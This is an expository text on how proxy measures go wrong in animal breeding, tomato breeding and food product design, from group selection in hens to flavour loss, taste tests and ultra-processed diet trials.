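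A new batch hatched every three weeks, with about five batches to a generation. Weight rose by 1.30 g per batch in the family cages and by 0.13 g (±0.40 g) in the mixed cages, so the mixed cages may have had no gain at all. In the later batches, fighting and cannibalism killed 6.6 per cent of the birds in the family cages and 8.5 per cent in the mixed cages.

The genetic estimates for these quail explain why the mixed cages made so little progress. The direct variance was 24.6 and the covariance −1.2, a correlation of only about −0.24. With 15 cage-mates, the response depends on 24.6 − (15 × 1.2) = 6.6, so harm to cage-mates cancels nearly three quarters of the gain. Because this sum is positive, the theory predicted slow progress rather than a decline.

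Individual selection raised output little in both quail experiments, but neither found a clear loss. Ellen and colleagues cite a clearer reversal in flour beetles, where individual selection for larger populations produced smaller ones in the next generation.

Housing relatives together also worked better than modelling the social effects. The line that Muir selected on total breeding value gained 0.52 g per batch, less than half as much as the line in family cages. Selecting on total breeding value can match or beat other methods if the breeder has accurate estimates of the social effects, but these are hard to get. Selection in family cages doesn't require them, because the harm that relatives do to each other already lowers their records.

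### Commercial use and its limits

One large egg-breeding company had used family groups without knowing why they helped. Muir says the company copied maize breeders, who judged whole rows because single plants vary too much. It was about to move its hens to single cages so that it could calculate individual breeding values with BLUP, and he warned that this would remove the source of its success. Many breeders of laying hens now test a rooster by keeping small groups of his daughters together, which automatically accounts for social effects. WATTAgNet's *Genomic selection programs prepare today's layers for varied environments* reports that companies place such groups on different farms and in different types of housing.

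Group selection increases inbreeding. When breeders keep or reject whole families, fewer families produce the next generation, and the loss of genetic variation limits later progress. Multilevel selection reduces this problem because breeders can still choose individuals from many families. Muir and colleagues calculate that, with half-siblings in each cage, a weight of 0.2 on the cage-mates' records would achieve nearly the same response as full group selection. With unrelated birds, the weight would need to be about 0.8.

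Selection achieved less when Ellen and colleagues tried it within a commercial breeding operation. They kept the breeding candidates in single cages and chose among them by how long their relatives survived in family groups. Hens from the high-survival line outlived those from the low-survival line by 26 to 29 days. Compared with an unselected group, however, the high-survival line lived 13 days longer in generation 1 and 19 days longer in generation 6, but 12 days less in generation 5. Survival data arrived so late that the breeders had to mate most birds before they had much to select on.

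Results from purebred hens may also carry over poorly to the crossbreds on farms. Between two crosses, the genetic correlation was almost 1 for direct effects but only 0.41 for social effects. Selecting on social effects is even harder in large flocks, because nobody knows which of the thousands of hens in a barn interact. By 2014, nobody had run a selection experiment on social effects in such groups.

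In pigs, one generation of selection for better social effects on growth did not change growth. The experimenters bred two groups that differed in their estimated effects on the growth of their group mates, but not in their estimated effects on their own growth. The pigs with better social effects bit ears less and did less damage to tails, so selection had changed their behaviour. The difference between the groups may have been too small to show up in their weight. The experimenters had also taken steps to limit harmful biting, which would have reduced the effect of biting on growth.

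Gentler animals can also do badly among ordinary ones. Muir says that the pig breeder Newsham Hybrids used group selection successfully until new owners took over and dropped the lines as "a bunch of pacifists" that got beaten up when farmers mixed them with other pigs. This is Muir's account alone, but the problem is plausible, because a pig bred for peaceful groups has no protection in an aggressive one.

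### Whether to change the hen or the cage

Animal-rights campaigners objected to the project. Mary Beth Sweetland of People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals told The Christian Science Monitor that it was "absurd" to spend years breeding a less aggressive chicken instead of developing humane housing. The American industry's minimum cage space at the time was 48 square inches per hen, about half a sheet of office paper. Muir replied that birds can adapt, and that from a hen's point of view there was "no place they'd rather be" than a battery cage.

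His experiment does not support that reply. He measured survival and egg production, which are good evidence about injury but weak evidence about what a hen would choose. Duncan pointed out that hens become very frustrated in the hour or so before laying, and argued for more space so that they could act as if they were nesting. Craig and Muir found that hens were more fearful in 12-hen cages than in single-hen cages. Selection had reduced the fighting, but they found that the selected and unselected lines usually did not differ in fearfulness.

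Muir's selection did not make the whole line gentle. In contests between pairs, males from the selected line were more aggressive than unselected males and tended to dominate them. Muir had selected on how groups of hens performed and had not taken their brothers' behaviour into account.

Farms that give hens more room would still need birds that don't injure each other. Feather pecking and cannibalism cause more trouble in larger groups, and Muir says that early floor pens had far more deaths than cages because hens had nowhere to escape from their attackers. Breeders would have to test their birds in the roomier housing.

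## Tomatoes: yield, firmness and colour against flavour

The weight of a tomato crop is an accurate measure of yield, but it does not measure flavour, which many people find lacking in supermarket tomatoes.

Chemical measurements support the complaint that modern tomatoes lack flavour. Tieman, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *A chemical genetic roadmap to improved tomato flavor*, measured flavour-related chemicals in 398 modern, heirloom and wild tomatoes. (Heirlooms are old varieties, most of which predate intensive commercial breeding.) The researchers had consumer panels taste some of these tomatoes to identify the chemicals that mattered most to flavour and liking. Modern commercial varieties contained significantly less of many of these chemicals than older varieties.

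For *The Chemical Interactions Underlying Tomato Flavor Preferences*, Tieman, Bliss and colleagues (2012) recruited 170 people to rate 66 varieties and some supermarket tomatoes over three seasons. Some heirlooms scored well below the supermarket fruit. Scores for supermarket tomatoes varied widely within a single season, possibly because of differences in harvesting, handling and storage. Breeding is therefore only part of the reason a particular tomato is bland.

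### Why breeders neglected flavour

*The dissection of tomato flavor* (Kaur, Abugu and Tieman, 2023) points out that buyers pay growers for quantity and not for flavour. Growers therefore have little interest in a tastier variety that yields less, and breeders who sell them seed have little reason to produce one.

Another obstacle is that flavour is expensive to measure. It depends on sugars, acids and *volatiles*, the compounds that evaporate from food and reach the nose. A tomato contains more than 400 detectable volatiles, of which about 25 to 30 contribute significantly to its flavour. In the 2012 study, an average of 85 people attended each tasting session and rated four to six varieties, so a breeder with 1,000 seedlings would need about 200 sessions to test them all once.

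When breeders neglected flavour, it got worse instead of staying the same, partly because larger fruit tend to contain less sugar. Suppose a plant can supply its fruit with 250 g of sugar. If it bears 5 kg of tomatoes, they contain 5 per cent sugar, but if a breeder raises the yield to 6 kg without raising the sugar supply, they contain only 4.2 per cent. Kaur and colleagues also blame *linkage drag*, in which plants that inherit a useful gene also inherit the genes near it on the chromosome. Some genes for heavier fruit or disease resistance are close to genes that reduce flavour, and a breeder who never measures flavour has no reason to separate them.

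Wang, Qi and colleagues (2022), in *Targeted approaches to improve tomato fruit taste*, say that breeders selected strongly against bitterness and paid some attention to sugar and acid. A breeder can reject a bitter tomato after one bite, but a slow loss of aroma over many generations is much harder to notice.

### Even colour and less sugar

The unripe fruit of many older tomato varieties has dark green shoulders around the stem. For about 70 years, breeders selected plants whose unripe fruit was pale green all over, because it ripened more evenly and growers could judge its maturity more easily. In a 2012 paper, Ann Powell and colleagues traced this trait, called *uniform ripening*, to a single gene. Science in the Classroom's *It's not easy being green tomatoes* reproduces the paper with notes.

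The gene normally makes a protein, GLK2, that controls the development of chloroplasts in the fruit. Chloroplasts are the green structures in which plants make sugar from light. In uniform-ripening tomatoes, one extra letter of DNA cuts the protein from 310 amino acids to 80, so it no longer works. The fruit's chloroplasts develop poorly, and it has less chlorophyll, which makes it look paler. Lupi, Lira and colleagues (2019) write in *Solanum lycopersicum GOLDEN 2-LIKE 2 transcription factor affects fruit quality* that most cultivated varieties now carry this mutation.

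Powell and colleagues found that ripe fruit with the working gene had 10 per cent more *soluble solids* (the substances dissolved in the juice, mostly sugar) than fruit with the mutation. In a separate experiment, they added related genes from the weed thale cress to a uniform-ripening tomato. The unripe fruit became dark green all over, and the ripe fruit had 40 per cent more glucose and fructose and 21 per cent more soluble solids. The 10 per cent figure is the better estimate of what breeders gave up, because the larger increases came from extra gene activity.

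How the gene raises sugar is less certain. Leaves supply most of a tomato's sugar, and the fruit makes at most about a fifth. To account for a 40 per cent rise, the fruit would have to triple its production, unless it also drew more from the leaves. *Tomato Fruit Development and Metabolism* describes the importance of photosynthesis in green fruit as debated, and cites work that found no sign of tomatoes taking in carbon dioxide to make sugar. But when Powell and colleagues grew uniform-ripening fruit in the dark, its soluble solids fell by a further 30 per cent, which suggests light on the fruit matters. Lupi and colleagues also got more soluble solids by increasing the gene's activity, but they suggest it may work by changing the enzymes that process sugar. The link between the gene and sugar therefore has good experimental support, even if the explanation turns out to be wrong.

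The mutation also lowers *carotenoids*, the red and orange pigments that the fruit breaks down into some of its fruity-smelling volatiles. But selection for colour did not always harm aroma. Kaur and colleagues note that breeders also favoured deep red fruit, which is rich in the pigment lycopene. Modern tomatoes therefore contain more of one pleasant volatile made from lycopene, though less geranylacetone, another volatile made from carotenoids.

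Shoppers can reasonably take an evenly red tomato to be ripe and therefore sweet. Breeding for uniform ripening makes the colour more even but lowers the sugar, which makes it a case of causal Goodhart. Powell and colleagues call the damage inadvertent, and for most of the 70 years breeders could hardly have known about it. By 1988, though, researchers had reported that a stretch of DNA close to the uniform ripening gene raised soluble solids, so breeders had some warning well before anyone identified the gene.

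### Firm fruit that ripens slowly

Growers also want tomatoes that keep well. A mutation called *rin*, short for ripening inhibitor, slows ripening and extends shelf life. *Sensory sacrifices when we mass-produce mass produce* (Folta and Klee, 2016) reports that commercial producers use it widely despite its potential effects on flavour. Ripening switches on many of the genes that make volatiles, so a mutation that disrupts ripening changes whole groups of volatiles at once.

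In *rin* and similar mutants, for example, a gene called *LoxC* is much less active or undetectable. It helps to make a family of grassy-smelling compounds that are the most abundant volatiles in the fruit. In the 2012 study, Tieman and colleagues tested tomatoes that they had genetically modified to make less than 2 per cent of the normal amounts of these compounds, with sugars, acids and other volatiles unchanged. Tasters could tell the modified tomatoes from ordinary ones but showed no significant preference for either. If *rin* makes tomatoes less enjoyable, the cause is probably something other than the missing grassy volatiles.

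More generally, firmer tomatoes seem to have poorer flavour. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Tomato Fruit Quality and Identification of Volatile Compounds* (2023) compared several types of tomato and found this correlation, but that doesn't show that a breeder could improve a tomato's flavour just by making it softer.

### Sugar as a substitute for flavour

A breeder who wants better flavour but cannot afford tasting panels might measure sugar instead. The usual instrument is a refractometer, which takes seconds to measure how strongly a drop of juice bends light. It gives the result in *degrees Brix*, where one degree corresponds to one gram of sugar in 100 grams of solution.

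In the 2012 study, people rated Matina tomatoes as about twice as sweet as Yellow Jelly Bean tomatoes, even though Matina contained less sugar. Matina had about 4,000 mg per 100 ml and Yellow Jelly Bean about 4,500 mg, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chemistry Make Healthy Foods More Appealing*. A breeder who chose between them by sugar content would have picked the one that tasted less sweet.

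Folta and Klee attribute the difference to volatiles, because Matina had significantly more of certain ones. When someone chews and swallows, volatiles rise behind the palate into the nose, and the brain combines their smell with the taste on the tongue. People may learn to associate some of these smells with sweet fruit, so that the smell alone makes food taste sweeter. Across the varieties in the 2012 study, three volatiles helped predict perceived sweetness even after the researchers accounted for fructose.

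Some mutant tomatoes make few carotenoid volatiles but have normal levels of sugars, acids and other volatiles. Tasters found these tomatoes less sweet and liked them less, but a breeder who measured only sugar would not have noticed a problem.

Brix has other weaknesses as a measure of sweetness. It includes acids and other dissolved substances, and it counts glucose and fructose equally, although Wang and colleagues describe fructose as more than twice as sweet as glucose.

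But the Matina example makes Brix look worse than it is. In the 2023 comparison, tomatoes with more soluble solids generally had better flavour. Kaur and colleagues cite a study in which sugars explained about 29 per cent of tomato sweetness and volatiles 62 per cent. If sugar alone accounts for 29 per cent of the variation in sweetness among a breeder's plants, its correlation with sweetness is √0.29, or 0.54, about the same as that between a cow's milk record and her breeding value in the earlier example. Selecting on Brix would still improve sweetness, but only by about half as much as selecting on sweetness itself could, if both sugar and sweetness follow a normal distribution.

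Raising the sugar content would also be expensive. A plant with 250 g of sugar to spare can fill 5 kg of fruit at 5 per cent sugar, but only 4.2 kg at 6 per cent. A grower who sells by weight would need to charge 20 per cent more per kilogram to earn the same revenue. Increasing aroma volatiles would not reduce yield in this way, because people can detect many of them in minute amounts. Pereira, Sapkota and colleagues therefore argue in *Natural Genetic Diversity in Tomato Flavor Genes* (2021) that breeders could improve aroma without reducing yield.

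Choosing which volatiles to increase also requires care. Flavour chemists used to rank them by *odour units*, the concentration of a compound divided by the lowest concentration that people can smell. By this measure, only 16 of the more than 400 volatiles were likely to contribute to tomato flavour. β-damascenone ranked highly because people can smell it at extremely low concentrations, but Tieman and colleagues found no association between it and flavour intensity in 2012. Odour units measure whether people can smell a compound on its own, not how it combines with others or whether anyone likes the result.

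### The Dutch water bombs

Commercial breeding can also restore flavour when buyers demand it. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, German newspapers and broadcasters mocked watery Dutch tomatoes as *Wasserbomben*, or water bombs. Germany was by far the largest market for Dutch tomatoes, and exports there soon collapsed. Schouten, Tikunov and colleagues say in *Breeding Has Increased the Diversity of Cultivated Tomato in The Netherlands* (2019) that this pushed breeders to balance yield and disease resistance with flavour. They take the history from a 2016 Dutch book and give no export figures, so it is hard to judge how much of the collapse was due to taste.

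Their own evidence comes from 90 greenhouse varieties that reached the market between 1950 and 2016. They chose about 12 from each decade at random and grew them all in the same greenhouse in 2017, so differences in growing conditions could not explain the results. They then tested 7,661 DNA markers and calculated the diversity within each decade as

H = 1 − Σp²

where p is the frequency of each variant at a marker and Σ means adding up the squares. H is the chance that two randomly drawn copies of the marker differ. If one copy in 100 carries a different variant, H is about 0.02, and if one in ten does, it is 0.18. Averaged over all markers, H was lowest in the 1960s and later rose to as much as eight times that level.

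This eightfold increase in genetic diversity includes DNA from wild relatives, which breeders began crossing into tomatoes in the 1970s to protect the plants against disease. One gene for virus resistance brought most of chromosome 9 with it, and by the 2010s, 93 per cent of the sampled varieties carried this segment. Such DNA adds to measured diversity whether or not it affects flavour, so the increase does not show a similar gain in flavour.

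Schouten and colleagues' chemical measurements are more relevant. The ratio of sugar to acid rose over the last three decades, partly because breeders introduced sweeter cherry tomatoes and partly because larger tomatoes became less acidic. Volatiles with sweet and floral smells increased, while those with smoky, musty or medicinal smells declined. These changes suggest better flavour, but the study reports no taste panel, and Matina shows how far perceived sweetness can differ from a sugar reading. The study also reports no yields, so it cannot show whether these changes came with lower yields.

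The volatiles became more diverse from the 1990s, and that timing is consistent with a response to the German mockery. However, breeders had begun to introduce a much wider range of fruit sizes in the 1980s, so some of the improvement may have come from a search for new products that was already under way.

The Dutch results and the Florida finding that modern tomatoes have lost flavour compounds can both be right, although they seem to conflict. Schouten and colleagues' oldest varieties came from the 1950s, when breeders had already selected greenhouse tomatoes for production. Many heirlooms in the Florida work are older, so flavour could have recovered since the 1960s without returning to its earlier level. The Florida researchers also studied tomatoes bred for open fields in North America, where growers had not lost a large export market to complaints about taste.

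### Whether buyers got what they wanted

Folta and Klee, who both work on fruit flavour, say that consumers asked for cheap produce all year round and breeders supplied it, so they do not blame breeders for the bland tomato. They compare the result to Ford's Model T, which many people could afford because Ford offered so little choice. On this view, the loss of flavour was largely an accepted trade-off. A poor family that could buy fresh tomatoes in February may well have thought it worthwhile.

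Shoppers can see a tomato's price, size and colour and feel its firmness before buying it, but they usually cannot taste it. Breeders therefore learn much more from sales about the qualities shoppers can judge in the shop than about flavour. Schouten and colleagues cite a finding that poor flavour is the most common reason for dissatisfaction with tomatoes, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that buyers knowingly gave up flavour. The German shoppers could at least avoid Dutch tomatoes as a group, but someone who dislikes a tomato with no recognisable name or origin cannot tell which tomatoes to avoid next time.

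Folta and Klee's argument is also more convincing for some losses than for others. Shoppers might reasonably accept less aroma for a lower price, but they could not choose to accept the loss of sugar from the uniform ripening mutation, because neither they nor most breeders knew about it.

### Predicting what people will like

Breeders can now use a tomato's chemistry to estimate how much people will like it before anyone tastes it. First, a panel rates a varied set of tomatoes while a laboratory measures the chemicals in fruit from the same plants. Researchers then fit a statistical model that relates the ratings to the chemistry. For a new plant, the breeder needs only the chemical measurements.

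One difficulty is that many compounds rise and fall together because the plant makes them in the same way. In 2012, Tieman and colleagues grouped 68 chemicals by how the plant produces them and removed those that largely duplicated others, leaving 27. Twelve of these were associated with flavour intensity, and seven of the twelve still helped predict it after the researchers accounted for fructose.

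Some aspects of flavour are much easier to predict than others. *The genetic and functional analysis of flavor in commercial tomato*, a 2020 study, found that smoky aroma depended on a single group of related compounds, while other characteristics depended on many unrelated ones. One chemical could also affect several characteristics, so a breeder who changes it to improve one may alter the others.

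DNA testing can make the process cheaper still. In 2017, Tieman and colleagues searched the genomes of their tomatoes for regions that affect sugars, acids and volatiles, and found some for most of their target chemicals. Breeders can test seedlings for the favourable variants and discard most of the plants before they fruit, much as cattle breeders test newborn calves.

Folta and Klee describe a more direct method tried in strawberries. Researchers skipped DNA markers and screened huge numbers of fruit for a pattern of volatiles that people were known to like. The screening is laborious, but it can find a good plant even if nobody knows which genes are responsible. The method cannot recover flavours that no longer exist in the breeding stock. Commercial strawberries descend from only about fifty founding lines, and Folta and Klee suggest crossing in wild relatives to widen the choice.

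A predicted liking score is still a proxy, and breeders could push it too far. Kaur and colleagues give the example of 2-phenylethanol and phenylacetaldehyde, which smell sweet and floral at low concentrations but nauseating at high ones. Plants with one piece of chromosome from a wild tomato contained up to 60 times as much 2-phenylethanol as the ordinary variety. If a model were trained on mild tomatoes, in which more of the compound is better, and extrapolated that trend without limit, it would score these plants very highly. This would be extremal Goodhart, and breeders could catch it by having people taste the highest-scoring fruit before breeding from it.

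Selecting for flavour alone can also harm other traits, just as selecting for yield, firmness and colour harmed flavour. Methyl salicylate, which smells of wintergreen, makes tomatoes less appealing, so a model that predicts how much people like a tomato would give higher scores to plants with less of it. But the compound also helps protect the plant from disease, so a breeder who selected on liking alone could end up with delicious tomatoes that get sick more often.

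The 170 tasters in the 2012 study had a median age of 22, and their average score may not reflect the tastes of older customers or those in other countries. Tieman and colleagues acknowledge that people will disagree about the best tomato, and suggest using the same data to breed for particular groups.

### Sweeter tomatoes without a smaller crop

Genetic changes can raise the sugar content of tomatoes without the loss of yield we would expect if the plant's sugar supply were fixed. When Powell and colleagues added the thale cress genes, the fruit contained 40 per cent more glucose and fructose, but the plants still produced as much fruit as before, and of the same size. This result makes it worth looking for other genes that affect how fruit makes or stores sugar.

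*Receptor-like kinase SlRLK-like positively regulates sugar accumulation and fruit ripening in tomato* (2025) describes one candidate gene. Increasing the gene's activity raised fructose by 20 to 30 per cent and sucrose by 42 to 66 per cent in mature green fruit, which is full-grown but not yet ripe. Those gains would be useful only if they lasted until the fruit was ripe. To judge the gene's commercial value, a breeder would also need to know the weight of ripe fruit per plant and whether tasters notice the difference.

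A tastier variety need not match the yield of existing ones if people will pay more for it. Wang and colleagues say consumers will pay a reasonable premium for taste, and Kaur and colleagues report some interest in higher-quality fruit among greenhouse growers. In the example with 250 g of sugar, the grower would need to receive the full 20 per cent premium after the packer and the shop had taken their shares.

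## Taste tests and texture in manufactured food

A soft-drink company can change the sugar in its recipe in an afternoon and have people taste the result the next day, whereas a tomato breeder needs years to turn a liking score into a new variety. Because the company can test changes so quickly, the liking score can become its target. Products tuned this way usually taste good to the people who tried them, but tasters cannot tell much from a few mouthfuls about whether the food is filling or healthy for someone who eats it every day.

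### Finding the bliss point

Product developers make several versions of a food that differ in sugar, salt, fat or texture, and ask people to rate each one, often on a scale from 1 to 9. As the sugar increases, the average rating usually rises and then falls. Howard Moskowitz, an American market researcher, popularised the term *bliss point* for the amount of sugar with the highest average rating.

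Suppose lemonades with 6, 10 and 14 per cent sugar get average scores of 5.2, 7.0 and 6.4. The simplest curve with a peak that fits these scores is

L = 7.075 − 0.075(x − 11)²

where L is the liking score and x is the percentage of sugar. The bliss point is 11 per cent. Nobody has tasted that version yet, so the developer makes it and checks.

With several ingredients, the curve becomes a *response surface*. Its formula has a linear and a squared term for each ingredient and a product term for each pair. The product terms allow the best amount of one ingredient to depend on the amount of another. For example, a sourer lemonade usually needs more sugar. The developer then looks for the highest point on the surface.

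Liking changes little near its peak. In the example, lemonade with 9 per cent sugar scores only 0.3 points below the best version, although it contains 18 per cent less sugar. A company that cared about sugar could accept the slightly lower score, but a developer told only to maximise L has no reason to.

The average score can also hide disagreement among tasters. The three lemonades would get the same averages if half the tasters liked 7 per cent sugar best and the other half liked 15 per cent best, with each group giving its favourite about 8.3. The 11 per cent lemonade, which has the highest average, would score only 7.1 with each group. Moskowitz met this problem in the 1980s when he tested dozens of spaghetti sauces for the Prego brand. He found that a large group of people wanted a chunky sauce, and the company began selling one.

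### Sips, whole cans and New Coke

The sweetness that is most pleasant in a first sip may be cloying by the end of the can. Suppose the lemonade curve describes sips, and the curve for a whole glass has the same shape but peaks at 9 per cent sugar. The 11 per cent version then beats the 9 per cent version by 7.1 to 6.8 in a sip test, but loses by the same margin over a whole glass. Repeated eating can change the result again, because people tire of some foods sooner than others.

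The best-known failure of a taste test is New Coke. In April 1985, Coca-Cola replaced its main drink with a sweeter recipe that most of the nearly 200,000 people in taste tests had preferred. Customers protested, and the company brought back the old recipe 79 days after the launch.

Malcolm Gladwell's book *Blink* (2005) popularised the idea that sip tests favour sweet drinks. A former product developer at Pepsi told him that take-home tests can give the opposite result. On this view, New Coke won its taste tests because tasters took only sips, not the amount they would drink at home.

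Others attribute New Coke's failure to attachment to the brand. Tasters compared unlabelled drinks, so the tests did not measure whether they would give up a product they had grown up with. In informal blind tests, Gay Mullins, who led a campaign to bring back the old recipe, either preferred the new one or could not tell the two apart.

The protests against New Coke fit attachment to the brand better than a sip-test bias, because they began before most people had drunk enough of the new drink to tire of it. But Coca-Cola changed the taste and withdrew the old product at the same time, so a sip-test bias can't be ruled out. Giving households unlabelled cases of each drink for a month would have measured that bias, but not the attachment to the brand.

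### Cookies and beer designed by machine

In 2017, Kochanski, Golovin and colleagues at Google used chocolate chip cookies to demonstrate *Bayesian optimisation*, a method for finding good settings when each trial takes a lot of time or money. *Bayesian Optimization for a Better Dessert* describes how the program models the way the score depends on the recipe, then suggests the recipe with the largest expected improvement.

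This often means trying a recipe whose score is uncertain. Suppose the best cookie so far scores 5.0. The model predicts 5.1 for one new recipe, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 4.8 for another, with a standard deviation of 0.8. If the predictions follow a normal distribution, the expected improvement is 0.11 points for the first and 0.23 for the second. The program picks the second because it has a better chance of being much tastier than anything tried so far.

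The team ran 144 experiments, 90 of them at Google's office in Pittsburgh. The first recipes varied the salt, sugar, vanilla and chocolate chips, and later ones included orange extract and cayenne pepper. Volunteers compared each cookie with a standard one. Each volunteer ate about 13 half-cookies per session, much more than a sip test involves.

The other 54 experiments took place at the company's headquarters in California, where the cookies were an ordinary lunchtime dessert. The catering staff insisted on the right to veto or edit recipes. They made most of their edits early on and came to trust even unusual suggestions. Kochanski and colleagues call this human check essential to the California experiments.

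The highest-rated California cookie averaged 5.4 on a scale where 5 meant "very good" and 6 meant "excellent". Some of that score was probably luck. Each recipe received roughly 56 ratings. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the top scorer among 54 equally good recipes would average about 0.4 points above its true score by chance. Baking the winner again for new tasters would remove this bias.

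All the optimised recipes contained less sugar than the Toll House recipe, the first published for chocolate chip cookies, and the California recipe had especially little. Maximising liking therefore doesn't always mean adding sugar. Tasters disagreed about cayenne, and Kochanski and colleagues name their single average score as a limitation. The score also didn't include calories. The researchers mention an earlier proposal to optimise a cookie recipe under a calorie limit, which would work much like a breeder's restricted index, but they knew of no experiments that had tried it.

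Researchers can also use a model to predict how much people will like a product from its chemistry, as they have with tomatoes. *Predicting and improving complex beer flavor through machine learning* (Schreurs, Piampongsant and colleagues, 2024) measured 226 chemical properties of 250 Belgian beers and trained models on 180,000 online reviews and on the scores of a 16-person panel that tasted the beers blind. For beers left out of training, the best type of model explained 67 per cent of the variation in the reviewers' appreciation but only 9 per cent in the panel's.

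Part of the gap may arise because averaging thousands of reviews removes noise that remains in a small panel's scores. But the reviewers also knew what they were drinking, and their scores correlated more strongly with price (0.49) than the blind panel's did (0.19). Most reviewers were enthusiasts who gave low scores to lager, so a brewer who relied on the model could neglect the kind of beer that sells best.

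Schreurs and colleagues then tested whether the model could improve a beer. They took a blond beer and raised several compounds that predicted high scores, along with some related ones, to near the top of the range for that style. The blind panel preferred the result, even without the extra alcohol. A similar mixture improved an alcohol-free beer. Each comparison used only 13 or 20 judgements, but the model had evidently learned something about taste from the reviews, as well as about price and reputation.

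The experiment changed several compounds at once, so it does not show which of them mattered. The model's most important predictor was ethyl acetate, which has a fruity, solvent-like smell. Its concentration rises and falls with those of other compounds, so its high rank may partly reflect their effects. Because of causal Goodhart, adding only ethyl acetate might improve a beer less than the brewer expected.

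The model predicts that liking levels off as the concentration of ethyl acetate rises, but in reality a lot of it makes beer smell of nail polish. Schreurs and colleagues explain that commercial beers rarely contain enough of an unpleasant compound to spoil them, so the model didn't learn that too much makes beer worse. They avoided this extremal Goodhart problem by keeping their additions within the range found in existing beers. Reward models trained on human ratings can fail in the same way outside their training data.

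### Do people overeat ultra-processed food?

Critics of the food industry argue that companies have made food so appealing that people eat more than is good for them. The debate centres on *ultra-processed food*, the most heavily processed of the four groups in the Nova classification. This group covers industrial products made largely from extracts and additives, such as sweets, many breakfast cereals and mass-produced bread. Some nutrition scientists think Nova is too imprecise to guide diets.

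The first randomised trial of ultra-processed diets was by Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019), in *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*. Twenty adults lived in a US National Institutes of Health research hospital for four weeks. They spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two on an unprocessed one, in random order, and could eat as much as they liked. The meals offered on the two diets were similar in calories, sugar, fat, salt and fibre.

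People ate 508 kcal more per day (standard error 106) on the ultra-processed diet than on the unprocessed diet. They gained 0.9 kg on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 kg on the unprocessed one. Some of the weight change may have been water, because they also ate more salt on the ultra-processed diet.

The participants rated the two diets about equally pleasant. The ratings differed by 4.8 points on a 100-point scale (standard error 3.1), so there may still be a small difference in liking. A company that compared these meals by liking score would have found little difference between them, even though one diet led people to eat hundreds of extra calories a day.

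Twenty people and one pair of menus are a narrow basis for conclusions about all ultra-processed food. One day each week, the participants stayed in a sealed chamber that measured their energy use, and ate from a menu reserved for those days. On those days they ate about the same number of calories on both diets. Confinement may have affected their appetite, or the result may depend on the dishes chosen for each diet.

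The UPDATE trial in England lasted longer and tested ultra-processed food that met the government's nutrition guidelines. *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines* (Dicken, Jassil and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 50 of the 55 adults who took part. All worked at a London hospital and had a high body mass index, and most were women. They ate the ultra-processed and minimally processed diets at home for eight weeks each, with a four-week break between them.

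Participants lost 2.06 per cent of their body weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.05 per cent on the ultra-processed one. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.14 to 1.87 percentage points. Dicken and colleagues estimate from the changes in body composition that energy intake differed by about 170 kcal a day between the diets, a third of the difference Hall and colleagues found. LDL cholesterol, a risk factor for heart disease, fell more on the ultra-processed diet.

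Before the trial, the participants already got about two thirds of their calories from ultra-processed food, and few of them followed the guidelines. They probably lost weight on the ultra-processed diet too because they switched to products that met those guidelines. They rated the flavour of the minimally processed diet lower and found its delivery and preparation less convenient. Ten people dropped out while on it, and none while on the ultra-processed diet. If they ate less because the food was less appealing, people might not keep up the diet after a trial ends.

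### Slowing people down with texture

Soft food needs less chewing, so people eat it faster and may take in more before they feel full. Researchers at Wageningen University in the Netherlands tested this in the Restructure trial, which used two diets that were both about 95 per cent ultra-processed. The foods in one diet had textures that people eat quickly, while those in the other had textures that slow eating.

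*Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets* (Forde, Heuven and colleagues, 2025) reports on 41 adults who ate each study diet for 14 days. The researchers told them the study was about protein, and only four guessed that it was about texture or eating speed. Participants ate weekday meals at the laboratory, where cameras recorded how fast they ate.

People ate 369 kcal less per day on the slow diet (95 per cent confidence interval 221 to 517), and the effect did not fade over the two weeks. Ninety per cent of them ate at least 80 kcal less. They liked the two diets equally, and their hunger before meals and fullness afterwards were about the same on both.

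Body weight did not differ between the diets, although body fat fell by 0.43 kg on the slow diet. The gap in intake adds up to about 5,200 kcal over 14 days, or roughly two thirds of a kilogram of fat. Ordinary shifts in body water could hide a difference of that size on the scales.

The diets differed in more than texture. Fat supplied 22 per cent of the energy on offer in the slow diet and 33 per cent in the fast one. When Forde and colleagues adjusted for this, the gap in intake was still 310 kcal. Protein supplied 21 per cent of the energy on offer in the slow diet and 16 per cent in the fast one. Some researchers think that people keep eating until they have had a fixed amount of protein, which would also lower intake on the slow diet. Forde and colleagues report that the nutrients people ate did not explain the result, but adjusting for such differences afterwards is less convincing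 than serving diets with matching nutrients.

Other Wageningen experiments support the idea that texture affects how much people eat. *Consistent effect of eating rate on food and energy intake* (Heuven, van Bruinessen and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 breakfasts and lunches, each on 15 people, with textures that made them fast or slow to eat. In *The sustained effect of texture-based eating rate on food intake*, an 11-day trial, people who ate less at slow meals did not make up for it later.

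### Which property is to blame

Explanations for the extra calories include palatability, energy density (calories per gram), eating speed and processing itself. The diets in the Hall trial had matching energy density only if drinks are counted. The ultra-processed meals contained little fibre, so the researchers dissolved fibre supplements in the drinks, and the drinks lowered the average energy density. Without drinks, the ultra-processed meals had about 85 per cent more calories per gram.

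The trial's figures imply that participants consumed about 2.2 kg of food and drink per day on the ultra-processed diet and 2.3 kg on the unprocessed one. They ate faster on the ultra-processed diet but did not eat more by weight, so the extra calories came from food with more calories per gram. Speed may still have contributed, because people might have eaten less of the richer food if they had eaten more slowly and had time to feel full.

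In Restructure, the two diets had the same energy density, and people ate 264 g less per day on the slow one. The trials therefore point to two ways of eating more calories, through richer food and through faster eating. *Ultra-Processing or Oral Processing?* combines them in the *energy intake rate*:

kcal per minute = kcal per gram × grams per minute

A soft food with 2 kcal per gram, eaten at 40 g a minute, provides 80 kcal a minute. A chewy food with 1 kcal per gram, eaten at 20 g a minute, provides 20. According to the article, comparisons of processed and unprocessed diets should account for this rate, which can be high for an unprocessed food and low for an ultra-processed one. The review *Ultra-Processed Foods in Early Life* describes an experiment in which texture affected intake from both minimally processed and ultra-processed meals.

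Later analyses of the Hall data show that people do not simply eat a constant weight of food. *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake* finds that participants on the unprocessed diet chose foods with few calories per gram, and so ate more food but fewer calories. *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis?* argues that people respond to the calories in energy-rich meals, which would limit the effect of energy density.

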